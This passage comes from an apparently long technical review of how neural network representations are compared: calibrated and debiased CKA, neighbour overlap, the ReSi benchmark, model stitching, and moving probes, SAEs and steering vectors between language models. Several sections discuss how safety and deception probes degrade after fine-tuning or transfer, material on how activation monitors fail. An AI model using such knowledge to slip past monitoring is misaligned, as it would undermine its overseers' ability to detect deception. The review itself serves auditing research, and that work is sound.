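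They caution that similarity has no true scale to check a score against, so the results can show whether there is calibrated evidence of convergence but can't prove or disprove it. They also note that the shuffling assumes the inputs are interchangeable. If an auditor takes 1,000 tokens from only 20 documents, the shuffles have to preserve the grouping by document, because tokens from the same document resemble each other. They see their hypothesis as a refinement of the Platonic one, since networks with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighbours.

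### Does the calibration remove too much?

Shi and colleagues responded that the calibration itself may have removed the trend in CKA. They note that CKA's chance level differs between layers. When we shuffle the inputs and search for the highest score, we tend to find the layers with the highest chance level, which need not be the layers with the highest score on the unshuffled inputs.

Suppose a small language model has a top similarity score of 0.40 with a vision model, and a large one has a top score of 0.45. The best-scoring layers have a chance level of 0.05 in both cases, but the highest chance level in any layer is 0.10 for the small model and 0.30 for the large one. If the thresholds are close to 0.10 and 0.30, the calibrated scores are 0.33 for the small model and 0.21 for the large one, so the small model now ranks higher. If we had compared only the best-scoring layers, the calibrated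 scores would have been 0.37 and 0.42.

The threshold did follow the highest chance level in all four families of language models that they tested. The table gives the correlation between model size and the highest CKA, averaged over vision models:

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

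The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA trends each come from only three model sizes, so either could easily be chance. When Shi and colleagues instead used fixed layers from the middle or end of the network, calibration didn't change the direction of the trend in any model family. They conclude that convergence in overall geometry remains an open question.

Their explanation is incomplete, though. They predicted that the LLaMA-1 trend would persist if they calibrated each pair of layers before taking the maximum, but it still reversed, to −0.88.

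The two studies also disagree about debiased CKA. Its chance level is zero for every layer, and Shi and colleagues' formula gives a standard deviation of only 0.0014 with 1,024 inputs. Calibration should therefore barely affect it, and in their experiments calibration changed the trend by at most 0.06. For Gröger and colleagues, however, the correlation fell from 0.65 to −0.01 after calibration, and it is hard to see why. One difference is that they pooled all the language models, whereas Shi and colleagues looked at each family separately.

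The trend in neighbour overlap may also be less reliable than it looks. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activations and then scaled each activation vector to length 1. With this preprocessing, the size trends for the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. When Shi and colleagues left out the clipping, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92. Calibration can't correct for a choice like this, because the shuffled scores are computed with the same preprocessing as the real score.

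### Leaving out the diagonal

Since the diagonal causes the inflation in wide layers, the obvious repair is to leave it out. Debiased CKA does this. Let aᵢⱼ and bᵢⱼ be the entries of the two tables of dot products, with zeros on the diagonal. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the sums of row i, and a and b the totals. Then

H(A, B) = [Σ aᵢⱼbᵢⱼ + ab/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2/(n − 2) × Σ aᵢbᵢ] / (n(n − 3))

debiased CKA = H(A, B) / √(H(A, A) × H(B, B))

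The terms with row sums and totals take care of the centring. Unlike ordinary CKA, the result can be negative.

In the earlier example with four photos of cats and cars, the two tables had nonzero entries in common only on the diagonal. Ordinary CKA was 0.5, but debiased CKA is −0.5. The negative score doesn't mean that the networks are opposites. With four inputs, the standard deviation under shuffling is 0.71, so neither score is evidence of how similar the networks are if the photos are a sample from a larger collection.

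Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, show how much this matters for brain recordings, which often have many more measurements than inputs. They compared two image networks with recordings of people looking at the same photos. Ordinary CKA was high even when they replaced the recordings with random numbers. Shuffling the real recordings lowered it only slightly for brain scans (fMRI) and not at all for magnetic recordings (MEG). Debiased CKA was zero for the random and shuffled data, slightly positive for the real fMRI data, and zero for the real MEG data. Without the shuffled control, both kinds of recording would have seemed to resemble the networks under ordinary CKA.

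Gröger and colleagues found that their calibrated CKA closely matches debiased CKA for a single pair of layers. Debiased CKA takes less computation because it needs no shuffling, but it doesn't correct for a search over layers.

### Similarity already present in the inputs

CKA can also be high just because both layers preserve which photos look alike, as the earlier comparison with an untrained network suggested. Neither shuffling nor debiasing removes this agreement, because it depends on how the photos are paired across the two layers. Gröger and colleagues found that calibrated CKA stayed at zero for unrelated random networks with the same inputs, but those inputs were random noise, which has much less structure than photos.

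Cui, Kumar and colleagues, in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, subtract the similarity of the inputs before comparing the networks. They compute a table K₀ of dot products between the raw inputs, and replace each network's table K with

K − αK₀

where α is the multiplier that makes the remaining entries as small as possible (in total squared size). After removing any negative eigenvalues, which a table of dot products can't have, they compute CKA as usual.

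One example compared two copies of an image network after adding so much noise to their weights that both were effectively random. The CKA between their first layers was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a pretrained network and a fine-tuned copy of it. After the correction, the scores were 0.43 for the random networks and 0.72 for the pretrained and fine-tuned networks, which is the order we would expect. The example used only 20 photos, so the chance level may have contributed to the 0.99.

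In a larger test, Cui and colleagues compared 50 pairs of trained networks with 50 pairs of random ones and counted how many trained pairs scored clearly higher than the random pairs. Averaged over eight blocks of layers, the share was 24% for ordinary CKA and 50% for the corrected version. In the third and fourth blocks, the corrected version identified every trained pair and ordinary CKA identified none. Neither version worked in the last four blocks.

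The correction can also remove similarity that comes from a shared feature. For example, two networks that both learn to track colour share a feature, even though photos with similar colours already have similar pixels. An auditor who wants to know what two networks represent should probably look at both scores, though the corrected one is more relevant to what they have learned.

### Outliers among the neighbours

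Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) found in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* that outliers can make neighbour overlap fail as badly as CKA. When they moved 2% of the inputs further and further away in random directions, neighbour overlap with the original layer fell almost to zero, both for artificial data and for a vision transformer's activations. This is unexpected, since moving one input far away should affect few of the other inputs' neighbours.

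The cause is using dot products to decide which inputs are close. An input with a very large activation vector has a very large dot product with any input whose vector points even slightly in the same direction. In the artificial data, 20 inputs (2%) were outliers. About half of them have a positive dot product with any given input, which is enough to fill all ten places among its nearest neighbours.

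This problem seems easy to avoid. With ordinary distances, a faraway outlier isn't a near neighbour of any other point, and scaling every vector to length 1 removes the advantage an outlier gets from its length. Huh and colleagues scaled their vectors, so the problem shouldn't affect their results. When a study covers language models with massive activations, it is worth checking which method it used.

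Soares and colleagues propose a different measure, the triplet similarity index, which is the probability that two networks agree on whether a random input A is closer to B or to C. Its chance level is 0.5 for any number of inputs and any width, as long as ties are rare. Moving 2% of the inputs can affect only about 6% of the triplets, so the score in their test could not fall below about 0.94. About 18,500 random triplets are enough to estimate the index to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, regardless of dataset size. But most random triplets compare inputs that are far apart, so the index depends little on the close neighbours on which vision and language models seem to agree.

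### The ReSi benchmark

With so many measures available, we would like to know which one is best. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, tested 24 of them on 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other). The benchmark has six tests, each of which assumes something about which representations ought to be similar. The table shows the results for BERT on film reviews. "Jaccard" is a version of neighbour overlap, and "neuron matching" is one-to-one matching by correlation:

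| Assumption | CKA | Procrustes | Jaccard | Neuron matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks with similar accuracy are more similar | −0.06 | −0.14 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| Networks with similar outputs are more similar | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.54 | −0.01 |
| So are networks trained with the same share of random labels | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| So are networks that rely equally on an artificial clue to the label | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
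| So are networks trained on equally altered text | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Layers close together are more similar than layers far apart | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The first two rows and the last row are rank correlations. The others measure how well the score distinguishes pairs of networks from the same group, and have a maximum of 1.

No similarity measure was best for all three types of data. Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity was the best choice for images. Procrustes always ranked in the top half, while SVCCA and representational similarity analysis did not stand out.

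The test with the artificial clue is probably the most relevant to auditing, because it shows whether a measure distinguishes networks that rely on different features. For an image network, CKA, Procrustes and Jaccard similarity all achieved perfect scores. For BERT, three neighbour-based measures shared the highest score of 0.64, while CKA scored only 0.38, even though it was the best measure for language on average.

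In *From Layers to Networks*, Khandait and Gerken (2026) introduce a measure that combines several layers instead of searching for the best pair. They convert each layer's matrix of dot products into the probabilities of a random walk between inputs, in which a step from one input to another is more likely if the layer represents them similarly. Multiplying the probability matrices of several layers gives a walk that takes one step in each layer. They then use CKA to compare the two networks' walks.

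On film reviews, this raised the best correlation with differences in accuracy from 0.35 to 0.43 for BERT, but only from 0.57 to 0.58 for SmolLM2, a larger language model. A related measure raised the correlation with differences in SmolLM2's outputs from 0.57 to 0.74. For BERT's outputs, an older neighbour-based measure still did better, at 0.56 compared with 0.40. The new measure also did better than CKA on the hardest test by Ding and colleagues, scoring 0.41 compared with 0.23 for antonyms.

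Small differences in these correlations mean little, because each is calculated from 45 pairs formed from just ten networks. The best choice of layers also varied between tests, with layers from throughout the network working best for accuracy and the deepest layers for outputs. Choosing layers to suit the test is another kind of search, which may explain part of the improvement. Khandait and Gerken acknowledge that their measures don't do well everywhere either, and their results on graphs were mixed.

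The benchmark's ground truth is based on the networks' behaviour and training, not their features. Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that two networks can behave identically and still work differently inside, in which case a measure that correctly detects the difference would lose points. They tested only classifiers and, except in the test of layer order, used only the last hidden layer. A measure could do well on all six tests and still be poor at predicting whether a deception probe from one language model will work on another.

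## Stitching one network's layers to another's

Stitching feeds one network's activations into the later layers of another and checks whether the combined network still works, whereas whole-layer scores only compare activations.

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced the method for image classifiers. The usual procedure has five steps:

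1. Freeze the weights of two trained networks.
2. Take the early layers of one network (the sender) and the late layers of the other (the receiver).
3. Put a small map, the stitch, between them.
4. Train the stitch, and nothing else, until the combined network does the receiver's task as well as possible.
5. Test the combined network on new inputs and compare it with the intact receiver.

If A is the sender, B the receiver and s the stitch, the combined network computes

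B_late(s(A_early(x)))

and the stitching penalty is its error minus the error of B. The stitch usually multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant to each result. To keep it small, researchers use the same matrix at every position in an image, or at every token in a transformer.

Lenc and Vedaldi's receiver was an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes. The intact AlexNet had an error of 43%. When Lenc and Vedaldi joined networks without a stitch, the error was over 99%, as we'd expect if neurons have no natural order. The table gives the error with a stitch for three senders that differ in their training data. (Places is a collection of photos of scenes.)

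| Layers taken from the sender | ImageNet | ImageNet and Places | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| First two | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| First three | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| First four | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| First five | 50% | 52% | 65% |

The early layers are nearly interchangeable even if the networks learned different tasks, but the fifth layer depends much more on the task.

### Networks that stitch well despite a low CKA

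In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) used stitching to test whether all good networks learn roughly the same representations. For each of six architectures, they trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in random seed. Stitching lowered accuracy by at most 3 percentage points at any layer, although CKA between such networks can be as low as 0. Results were similar when the two networks were trained on separate sets of photos.

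They also stitched networks with different training objectives. One had learned its features from unlabelled photos, using a method called SimCLR, and the other had learned from labels. On CIFAR-10, CKA between them ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, but the penalty never exceeded 3 points. In similar experiments on ImageNet, the penalty stayed within about 5 points.

CKA and stitching can give different results because a stitch can discard whatever the receiving network doesn't use. Suppose we add 1,000 columns of random numbers to a layer. Its CKA with the original layer falls, but a stitch can give the new columns zero weight and perform just as well. Bansal and colleagues consider this an advantage, since the random columns don't matter for the task. It is less helpful for auditing, because a stitch could also discard a feature for deception if the task didn't depend on it.

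Stitching early layers can also have a low penalty when the two networks were trained very differently. Bansal and colleagues trained one network only to distinguish animals from objects, and its first half worked as well in a ten-class network as that network's own first half.

### Why the direction matters

Stitching from A to B can succeed when stitching from B to A fails. Suppose A's layer represents a dog's breed, while B's layer represents only whether a photo shows a dog or a cat. A simple map can turn every breed into "dog", but no map can recover the breed from B's layer because that layer doesn't contain the information.

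Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, proved a general version of this. Let Z_A and Z_B be the sender's and receiver's layers and Y the correct answer. If the stitch can be any function, and the receiver's late layers make the best possible use of their input, then stitching costs nothing exactly when

I(Z_B; Y | Z_A) = 0

A successful stitch means that the sender's layer has all the information about the answer that the receiver's layer has. Showing that two layers are equivalent therefore takes two successful stitches, one in each direction. Almudévar and Ortega propose dividing each stitched network's accuracy by its receiver's own accuracy and reporting the lower of the two ratios.

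Whether two layers are equivalent also depends on the task. If they contain the same information about breeds, they must contain the same information about dogs versus cats, but one may still lack information about the colour of a dog's collar.

The penalty can even be negative. Bansal and colleagues replaced the early layers of a network trained on 10,000 photos with those of a network trained on 25,000, and its accuracy improved. Early layers from a wider network also improved a narrower one, but early layers from the narrower network didn't improve the wider one. CKA is symmetric, so it can't show which of two layers is better.

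Some of the improvement may come from the stitch, however. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) found that stitching a network to itself raised its accuracy, even though the layers were the same. They also found pairs of networks that improved each other, though they can't both be the better network.

### Two ways to find the map

Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, compared two ways to find a stitch. Task-loss matching is the procedure described above, in which training adjusts the stitch to improve the final output. Direct matching ignores the output and tries to reproduce the receiver's own activations. If X and Y are the representation matrices of the sender's and receiver's layers on the same inputs, it chooses the matrix M that minimises

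‖XM − Y‖²

This is ordinary least squares, so it has an exact solution and needs no gradual training. It also gives a similarity score, the share of the receiver's variance that the sender can predict:

R² = 1 − ‖XM − Y‖² / ‖Y‖²

Task-loss matching worked better than direct matching. In ResNet-20, a small image classifier, it kept nearly all of the receiver's accuracy at most layers and at least 80% at the worst one. Direct matching did fairly well at many layers but failed badly at several others.

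Direct matching can fail because it weights all variance equally. Suppose 99% of the variance in the receiver's layer is the brightness of the photo, which the receiver's later layers ignore, and 1% is the class. If the sender represents only brightness, direct matching gets an R² of 0.99, but the stitched network can do no better than guess. The stitched network can be as accurate as the receiver if the sender represents only the class, even though the R² is then 0.01.

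When Csiszárik and colleagues started from the least-squares map and trained it further on the task loss, the stitched network's predictions improved while R² fell. R² had to fall because the least-squares map maximizes it. CKA between the stitched activations and the receiver's own also fell, which was less predictable. CCA can't track this training because invertible linear maps don't change it.

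In another experiment, they stitched a network to itself and trained the stitch to lower CKA without changing the predictions. CKA fell below 0.7 with almost no loss of accuracy. Their ordinary stitches between ResNets with different seeds had an average CKA of 0.92, so a stitch can work about as well with a much lower CKA.

Similarity scores are also poor at predicting which layers will stitch well. *KLAS* (2026) stitched image models of different sizes to get a better balance between accuracy and computation. It tested how many of a known set of stitch configurations each score recovered. CKA recovered 5.5%, mean squared error 27.8%, and a score based on KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, 88.9%.

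### Stitching late layers into early ones

A low penalty is meant to show that the receiver can use what the sender represents. It could also occur because the stitch does part of the task itself, or because it produces activations that no real input would cause but that happen to make the receiver answer correctly.

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found reason to suspect this in *Model Stitching*. They trained 16 small ResNets on CIFAR-10 and stitched every block of layers in each network to every block in each of the others. A late layer could replace almost any earlier layer in the receiving network with high accuracy, although they had expected each layer to fit only one or two places, at about the same depth. Stitching an early layer into a late position worked much less well, and layers from untrained networks mostly failed.

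This could have an innocent explanation. A stitch could take the class from a late layer and give the receiving network some activation that leads to the right output. Almudévar and Ortega expect stitches from late layers to early ones to fail because networks discard information from layer to layer, but a good classifier keeps information about the class, which is all their theorem requires.

Hernandez and colleagues suspected that the stitches were "hacking" the receiver in this way. They measured how far the stitched activations were from the receiver's normal ones, and did the same for stitches trained to match those normal activations. The ordinary stitches usually produced activations that were further away, but the difference was too small to settle the question.

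Balogh and Jelasity found clearer evidence in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024). They repeated Kornblith and colleagues' test, which tries to match each layer to the corresponding layer in another network, using ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. They also added an easier version within a single network, where each layer's correct match is itself.

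| Measure | Same ResNet | Same transformer | ResNet, other seed | Transformer, other seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with task-loss stitch | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Accuracy with direct stitch | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Error of direct match | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

With task-loss stitches, a layer of a vision transformer seemed most similar to itself only 24% of the time. Any reasonable measure of similarity should pass this test, and all the other measures did.

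To find out why, Balogh and Jelasity trained a separate detector for each layer to distinguish the layer's activations on CIFAR-10 photos from its activations on unrelated images. They then ran the detectors on stitched activations. In most cases the detector could separate these completely from the layer's normal activations, even though the stitched networks were usually very accurate. This happened even with some stitches from a layer to itself. Those stitches started as the identity map, which changes nothing, so they produced normal activations until training made them produce abnormal ones.

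### Direct matching as a remedy

Balogh and Jelasity recommend finding the stitch by direct matching and then measuring the accuracy of the combined network. In their experiments, whenever this accuracy was high, the detectors classified the stitched activations as normal. Accuracy was low when the stitch couldn't produce normal activations.

They also repeated two of Ding and colleagues' tests on image models, one that deletes principal components and one that compares different seeds and layers. Across three image datasets and two architectures, directly matched stitches had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.98 with differences in probe accuracy, while CKA's correlations were as low as 0.63. Procrustes distance, which Ding and colleagues had favoured, had no significant correlation in one case.

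However, direct matching can miss similarities that matter. Hernandez and colleagues got low accuracy from stitches trained to match activations, even after training them for much longer than their ordinary stitches. Lenc and Vedaldi saw a related problem earlier, when they mapped activations for upside-down photos to those for the originals. From the third layer on, maps trained on the classification task led to fewer classification errors than maps trained to reconstruct the activations, even though they reconstructed the activations less accurately.

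Direct matching tends to underestimate how well a receiver can use the sender's activations, and task-loss matching tends to overestimate how similar the layers are. If both methods give high accuracy, we can be fairly confident that the stitch isn't relying on abnormal activations.

### Shape, colour and class

Two networks can pass both tests and still use different features. Suppose we train two classifiers on photos of yellow bananas and red tomatoes. One classifier uses only colour, and its final layer gives (3, 0) for yellow and (0, 3) for red. The other uses only shape, and its final layer gives (4, 1) for long and (1, 4) for round. The stitch

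(x, y) → ((4x + y)/3, (x + 4y)/3)

sends (3, 0) to (4, 1) and (0, 3) to (1, 4). On these photos, the stitched network is always right, the direct match is exact, and every activation is one that the receiver normally produces. But a red banana gives (0, 3) in the colour network, which the stitch turns into (1, 4), so the stitched network calls it a tomato. The intact shape network would call it a banana.

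Smith and colleagues did almost this experiment with handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. They trained one network to recognise digits on backgrounds of random colours, so it had to use shape. They trained another to recognise the background colour and ignore the digit. Then they stitched the colour network into the shape network, using images in which each digit had its own background colour. At all five positions they tried, the stitched network was more accurate on these images than the shape network alone.

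The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues used plain coloured images with no digits, and a receiver trained on greyscale digits. The stitched network got 100% of the colours right, compared with the receiver's 99% on its own digits.

They also replaced the sender with random numbers, arranged in one cluster per class. The stitched network classified this noise with 97–100% accuracy when the stitch was at the third of six positions in an ImageNet classifier or later, but with less than 5% accuracy at the first two. The classifier's own accuracy on photos was 76%.

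Linear algebra explains why this is so easy. Let m₁, …, m_k be the average activations for k classes in the sender. If none of them is a weighted sum of the others, some matrix sends each mᵢ to any target tᵢ we choose, including targets that make the receiver output the right classes. If each class's activations cluster tightly enough, they all land near their target, regardless of what the sender used to form the clusters. When Smith and colleagues spread the noise out so that the clusters overlapped, accuracy dropped. They also stitched a digit classifier to itself with the labels shifted by one, so that a 7 should come out as an 8, and this worked too, especially in later layers.

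Some networks don't stitch together well. Smith and colleagues took a network trained on photos with altered textures, which has to rely more on shape, and stitched it into the ordinary ImageNet classifier. Accuracy never exceeded 49%. They think this is because the network trained on altered textures separates the classes less well, not because it uses different features.

### Training on inputs that look the same to the sender

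Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, confirmed that direct matching doesn't solve this problem. They added pixels to CIFAR-10 photos whose colour indicated the class. A network trained on these marked photos relied on the pixels so heavily that it was barely better than chance on normal photos. At deep layers, it still stitched well into a normal classifier, whether they fitted the stitch by direct matching or by training on the output.

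To solve this, they train the stitch on artificial images. For each photo, they start from random noise and adjust it until it produces almost the same activations in the sender as the photo does. They train the stitch to reproduce the receiver's response to the resulting image, then test the combined network on ordinary photos.

In the fruit example, the artificial image for a banana might be a patch of yellow noise. The colour network responds to it as it would to a banana, but the shape network's response won't be (4, 1), so the stitch never learns to turn yellow into a long shape. With this method, agreement between the stitched network and the receiver fell to chance for the sender that relied on pixels, but it fell much less for a sender that differed only in its random seed.

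The method has to use the receiver's responses as the training target. If the stitch trains on the true labels instead, the artificial images make no difference, because the sender responds to them as it does to the photos. Athanasiadis and colleagues also point out that there is no independent measure of true similarity to check the results against, and they tested only image classifiers.

### Controls for a stitching experiment

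These results suggest several controls:

- Keep the map small for the amount of data. A linear stitch from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B would have about 8.3 million weights. With only 500 examples, it could fit almost any targets exactly, which is the same problem that CCA has with wide layers. Retraining all the receiver's late layers is worse still, since Bansal and colleagues found that it can fail to distinguish a trained sender from an untrained one.
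- Repeat the experiment with an untrained sender. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests using this to quantify unwanted learning by the stitch. Bansal and colleagues found a low penalty for untrained early layers, so success there is weak evidence of shared learning. Random clusters are a useful second control, because an untrained network doesn't separate the classes.
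- Stitch the receiver to itself, to see how much the stitch adds on its own.
- Test on held-out inputs, and also on shifted inputs where the possible cues disagree, such as red bananas. Athanasiadis and colleagues swapped the coloured pixels between classes and found that stitches had exploited them even when neither network had encountered them in training.
- Check that the stitched activations are normal for the receiver, either with a detector or by comparing the result with direct matching.

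Balogh and Jelasity consider task-loss matching suitable for showing that two layers are not similar, because it succeeds so easily. But a stitch can fail even when a good map exists. Csiszárik and colleagues found that training from a random start sometimes gets stuck on a poor map, so a stitch's accuracy is only a lower bound on the best achievable accuracy. Starting from the least-squares map makes getting stuck less likely.

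These experiments all used image models, and some of the problems may be milder in language models. A matrix acting on 2,304 dimensions can map at most 2,304 class averages to arbitrary targets, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. A low stitching penalty on ordinary text should therefore be harder to get just by relabelling clusters. But if an auditor trains a stitch on examples labelled only "honest" or "deceptive", the stitch has only two clusters to match, and almost any two layers that separate them will stitch well.

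## Moving probes, dictionaries and steering vectors between models

Stitching tests whether one network can run on another's activations. Auditors need only that a tool built on one model keeps working on the next. The tool may be a probe, an SAE or a steering vector (a direction added to a model's activations to change its behaviour). Researchers can test whether it transfers directly by applying it to the next model and checking its results.

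Two models' activation spaces have different axes and often different widths, so moving a probe, dictionary or steering vector between them usually requires a map from one model's activations to the other's. Researchers normally fit this map on ordinary text without labels for the property of interest, so the map itself can't learn to separate examples by that property, as a stitch trained on labelled examples could.

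If a probe still works after the move, the property is linearly readable in both models, at least on the inputs tested. The models may still represent it differently. In the modular addition networks, each coordinate of the disc is the sum of two torus coordinates, so we can rewrite any linear probe for the disc as a probe for the torus that gives the same scores, even though the torus stores information that the disc lacks.

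### Affine maps within a model family

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, moved tools between two sizes of Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2. For each pair they trained two affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) between the models' residual streams:

y ≈ Ux + u and x ≈ Dy + d

where x is the smaller model's activation vector and y is the larger model's. Training minimised the errors of both maps and added a penalty when a trip to the other model and back failed to return the original activation. To choose the layers, they took a fixed layer of the smaller model and the layer of the larger one with the highest SVCCA.

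They first used the maps as stitches and compared the combined models' losses with those of the intact models:

| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Early layers from small, late from large | Early layers from large, late from small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m and 160m | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2-2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

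All six combinations did worse than the small model alone, so the maps discard some information that the later layers use. Chen and colleagues still describe the combinations' losses as close to those of the intact models.

The maps can also turn an SAE for the small model into one for the large model. We take an activation y from the large model, map it down, run the small model's SAE on it, and map the result back up. If the original SAE computes z = σ(Wx + b) and x̂ = W′z + b′, the whole sequence is

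z = σ(WDy + Wd + b)

ŷ = UW′z + Ub′ + u

This is also an SAE, with encoder WD and decoder UW′. For Gemma, D reduces 3,584 dimensions to 2,304, so the new encoder discards at least 1,280 dimensions of the larger model. The transferred SAEs reconstructed activations worse than SAEs trained on the larger model.

The transferred weights were more useful as a starting point for further training. On Pythia-160m, an SAE that started from them needed 30–50% less computation to explain about 90% of the variance than one that started from random weights. This comparison includes the computation for the maps but assumes that the small model's SAE already exists. For small dictionaries, the maps take more computation than they save. The latents also stayed closer to their starting directions than randomly initialised ones did. If we later matched the two models' dictionaries, some of the similarity would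 probably be there because one began as a copy of the other.

Averaged over eight classification tasks, probes trained on Pythia-70m were about as accurate on activations mapped down from Pythia-160m as probes trained on Pythia-160m itself. Probes that used only a few transferred SAE latents did better than chance on most tasks, but needed retraining to come close to that accuracy.

Steering vectors transferred less consistently. To make one Gemma model answer in another language, Chen and colleagues computed the difference between its average activations on that language and on English. They then transferred this vector to the other Gemma model. It worked about as well as the second model's own vector for some languages but hardly worked for others, and it tended to work better for more common languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions gave weaker results.

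Chen and colleagues also looked at which SAE latents transfer. They had a language model change the subject matter of sentences while keeping their structure. They classed latents that were active on every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, as structural and the rest as semantic. They then correlated each latent's estimated contribution to the next-token prediction in GPT-2 small with that of its transferred version in GPT-2 medium. Structural latents transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or badly. A latent for deception would presumably be semantic, so a good average for the whole dictionary would be weak evidence that this latent had transferred well.

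One latent in GPT-2 small switches off a later attention head by directing its attention to the first token. After transfer to GPT-2 medium, it did the same to a head there, but it also acted as a latent that switches attention on. Chen and colleagues couldn't explain this second role.

### Reading and writing need different maps

The transferred SAE's encoder uses D and its decoder uses U. Probes likewise use D because they read activations, and steering vectors use U because they change them.

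Suppose the second model stores the same two numbers as the first but makes the second number ten times larger, so that (x₁, x₂) becomes (x₁, 10x₂). The steering vector (1, 1) then becomes (1, 10). A probe that computes x₁ + x₂ has to change from (1, 1) to (1, 0.1) to keep computing the same sum. If we used (1, 10) as the probe, it would compute x₁ + 100x₂. Apart from uniform rescaling, steering vectors and probes transform the same way only when the map between the models is a rotation.

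The constant u should be left out when moving a steering vector, because it cancels when we subtract one activation from another. Chen and colleagues leave it out. The *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) also moves steering vectors from small models to larger ones in the same family, but it includes u, which shifts every vector by the same amount.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two kinds of transfer across model families, using Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted the maps on 12,800 neutral texts and tested them on truthfulness and sentiment. They scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a random example with the property scores higher than a random example without it. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

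In all twelve combinations of concept and model pair, the moved probe kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the second model's own probe. Because the second model's own probes were nearly perfect, this loss greatly increases the error rate. For example, if a probe with an AUROC of 0.97 keeps 85% of its advantage over chance, its AUROC falls to 0.90, and the share of positive–negative pairs it ranks wrongly rises from 3% to 10%.

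Steering vectors kept 44–93% of their effect, which was less than the probes kept in 11 of the 12 combinations. However, nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. The maps also fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment worse than neutral text, so some of the loss may come from the maps rather than from any difference between the models.

They also found that the best direction for reading a concept usually isn't the best one for changing it, even within one model. Let Δμ be the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, and Σ the covariance within each group. They compared directions of the form

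(Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

When λ is very large, this direction points along Δμ. When λ is small, it turns away from directions that vary a lot for other reasons. For example, if Δμ is (1, 1) and the variances are 9 and 1, setting λ to zero gives (0.11, 1), which puts little weight on the noisy first dimension. When both directions were scaled to have the same side effects on unrelated text, the best probe direction for truthfulness changed the models' answers only 21–64% as much as Δμ did. For sentiment, the two worked about equally well. An auditor who has successfully moved a deception probe between models therefore can't assume that the same direction will suppress deception.

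### Larger models and updated copies

Some steering vectors still work when moved to much larger models. *VERS* (2026) mapped a direction from Qwen3-1.7B into larger Qwen3 models, the largest with 235 billion parameters. In every model, steering with the direction shortened the reasoning and reduced the number of paragraphs expressing doubt, although the steering strength had to suit each model. A more complex tool, which describes activations in words and then rebuilds them from the description, transferred less well. The rebuilt activations explained 63% of the variance on the original model but only 33–39% on two larger ones. The descriptions also carried little information specific to the larger model, which is the information an auditor would most want.

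Transfer between fine-tuned copies of a model often works without a map between their representations. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) took steering vectors that improve mathematical performance and swapped them between base, instruction-tuned and mathematical versions of the same models. In most swaps, the receiving model got some of the improvement that its own vectors gave it.

Fine-tuning a model can degrade probes trained on the original version. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained four kinds of safety probe on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then updated the models without retraining the probes. Quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 2% of cases. LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small matrices added to the weights, did so in 43% of cases, and fine-tuning a quantized model did so in 54%. Across all updates,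 AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for privacy probes and 8% for refusal probes.

The updated models still contained most of the information, since probes retrained on them recovered most of the lost performance. Realigning the new activations with the old ones, without any labels, repaired all 111 probes that needed it in the repair test. So fine-tuning seems mostly to have moved these properties to slightly different directions.

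### Describing activations by their angles to shared examples

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid fitting a map between the models. They describe each activation by how far it is from a shared set of examples, called anchors:

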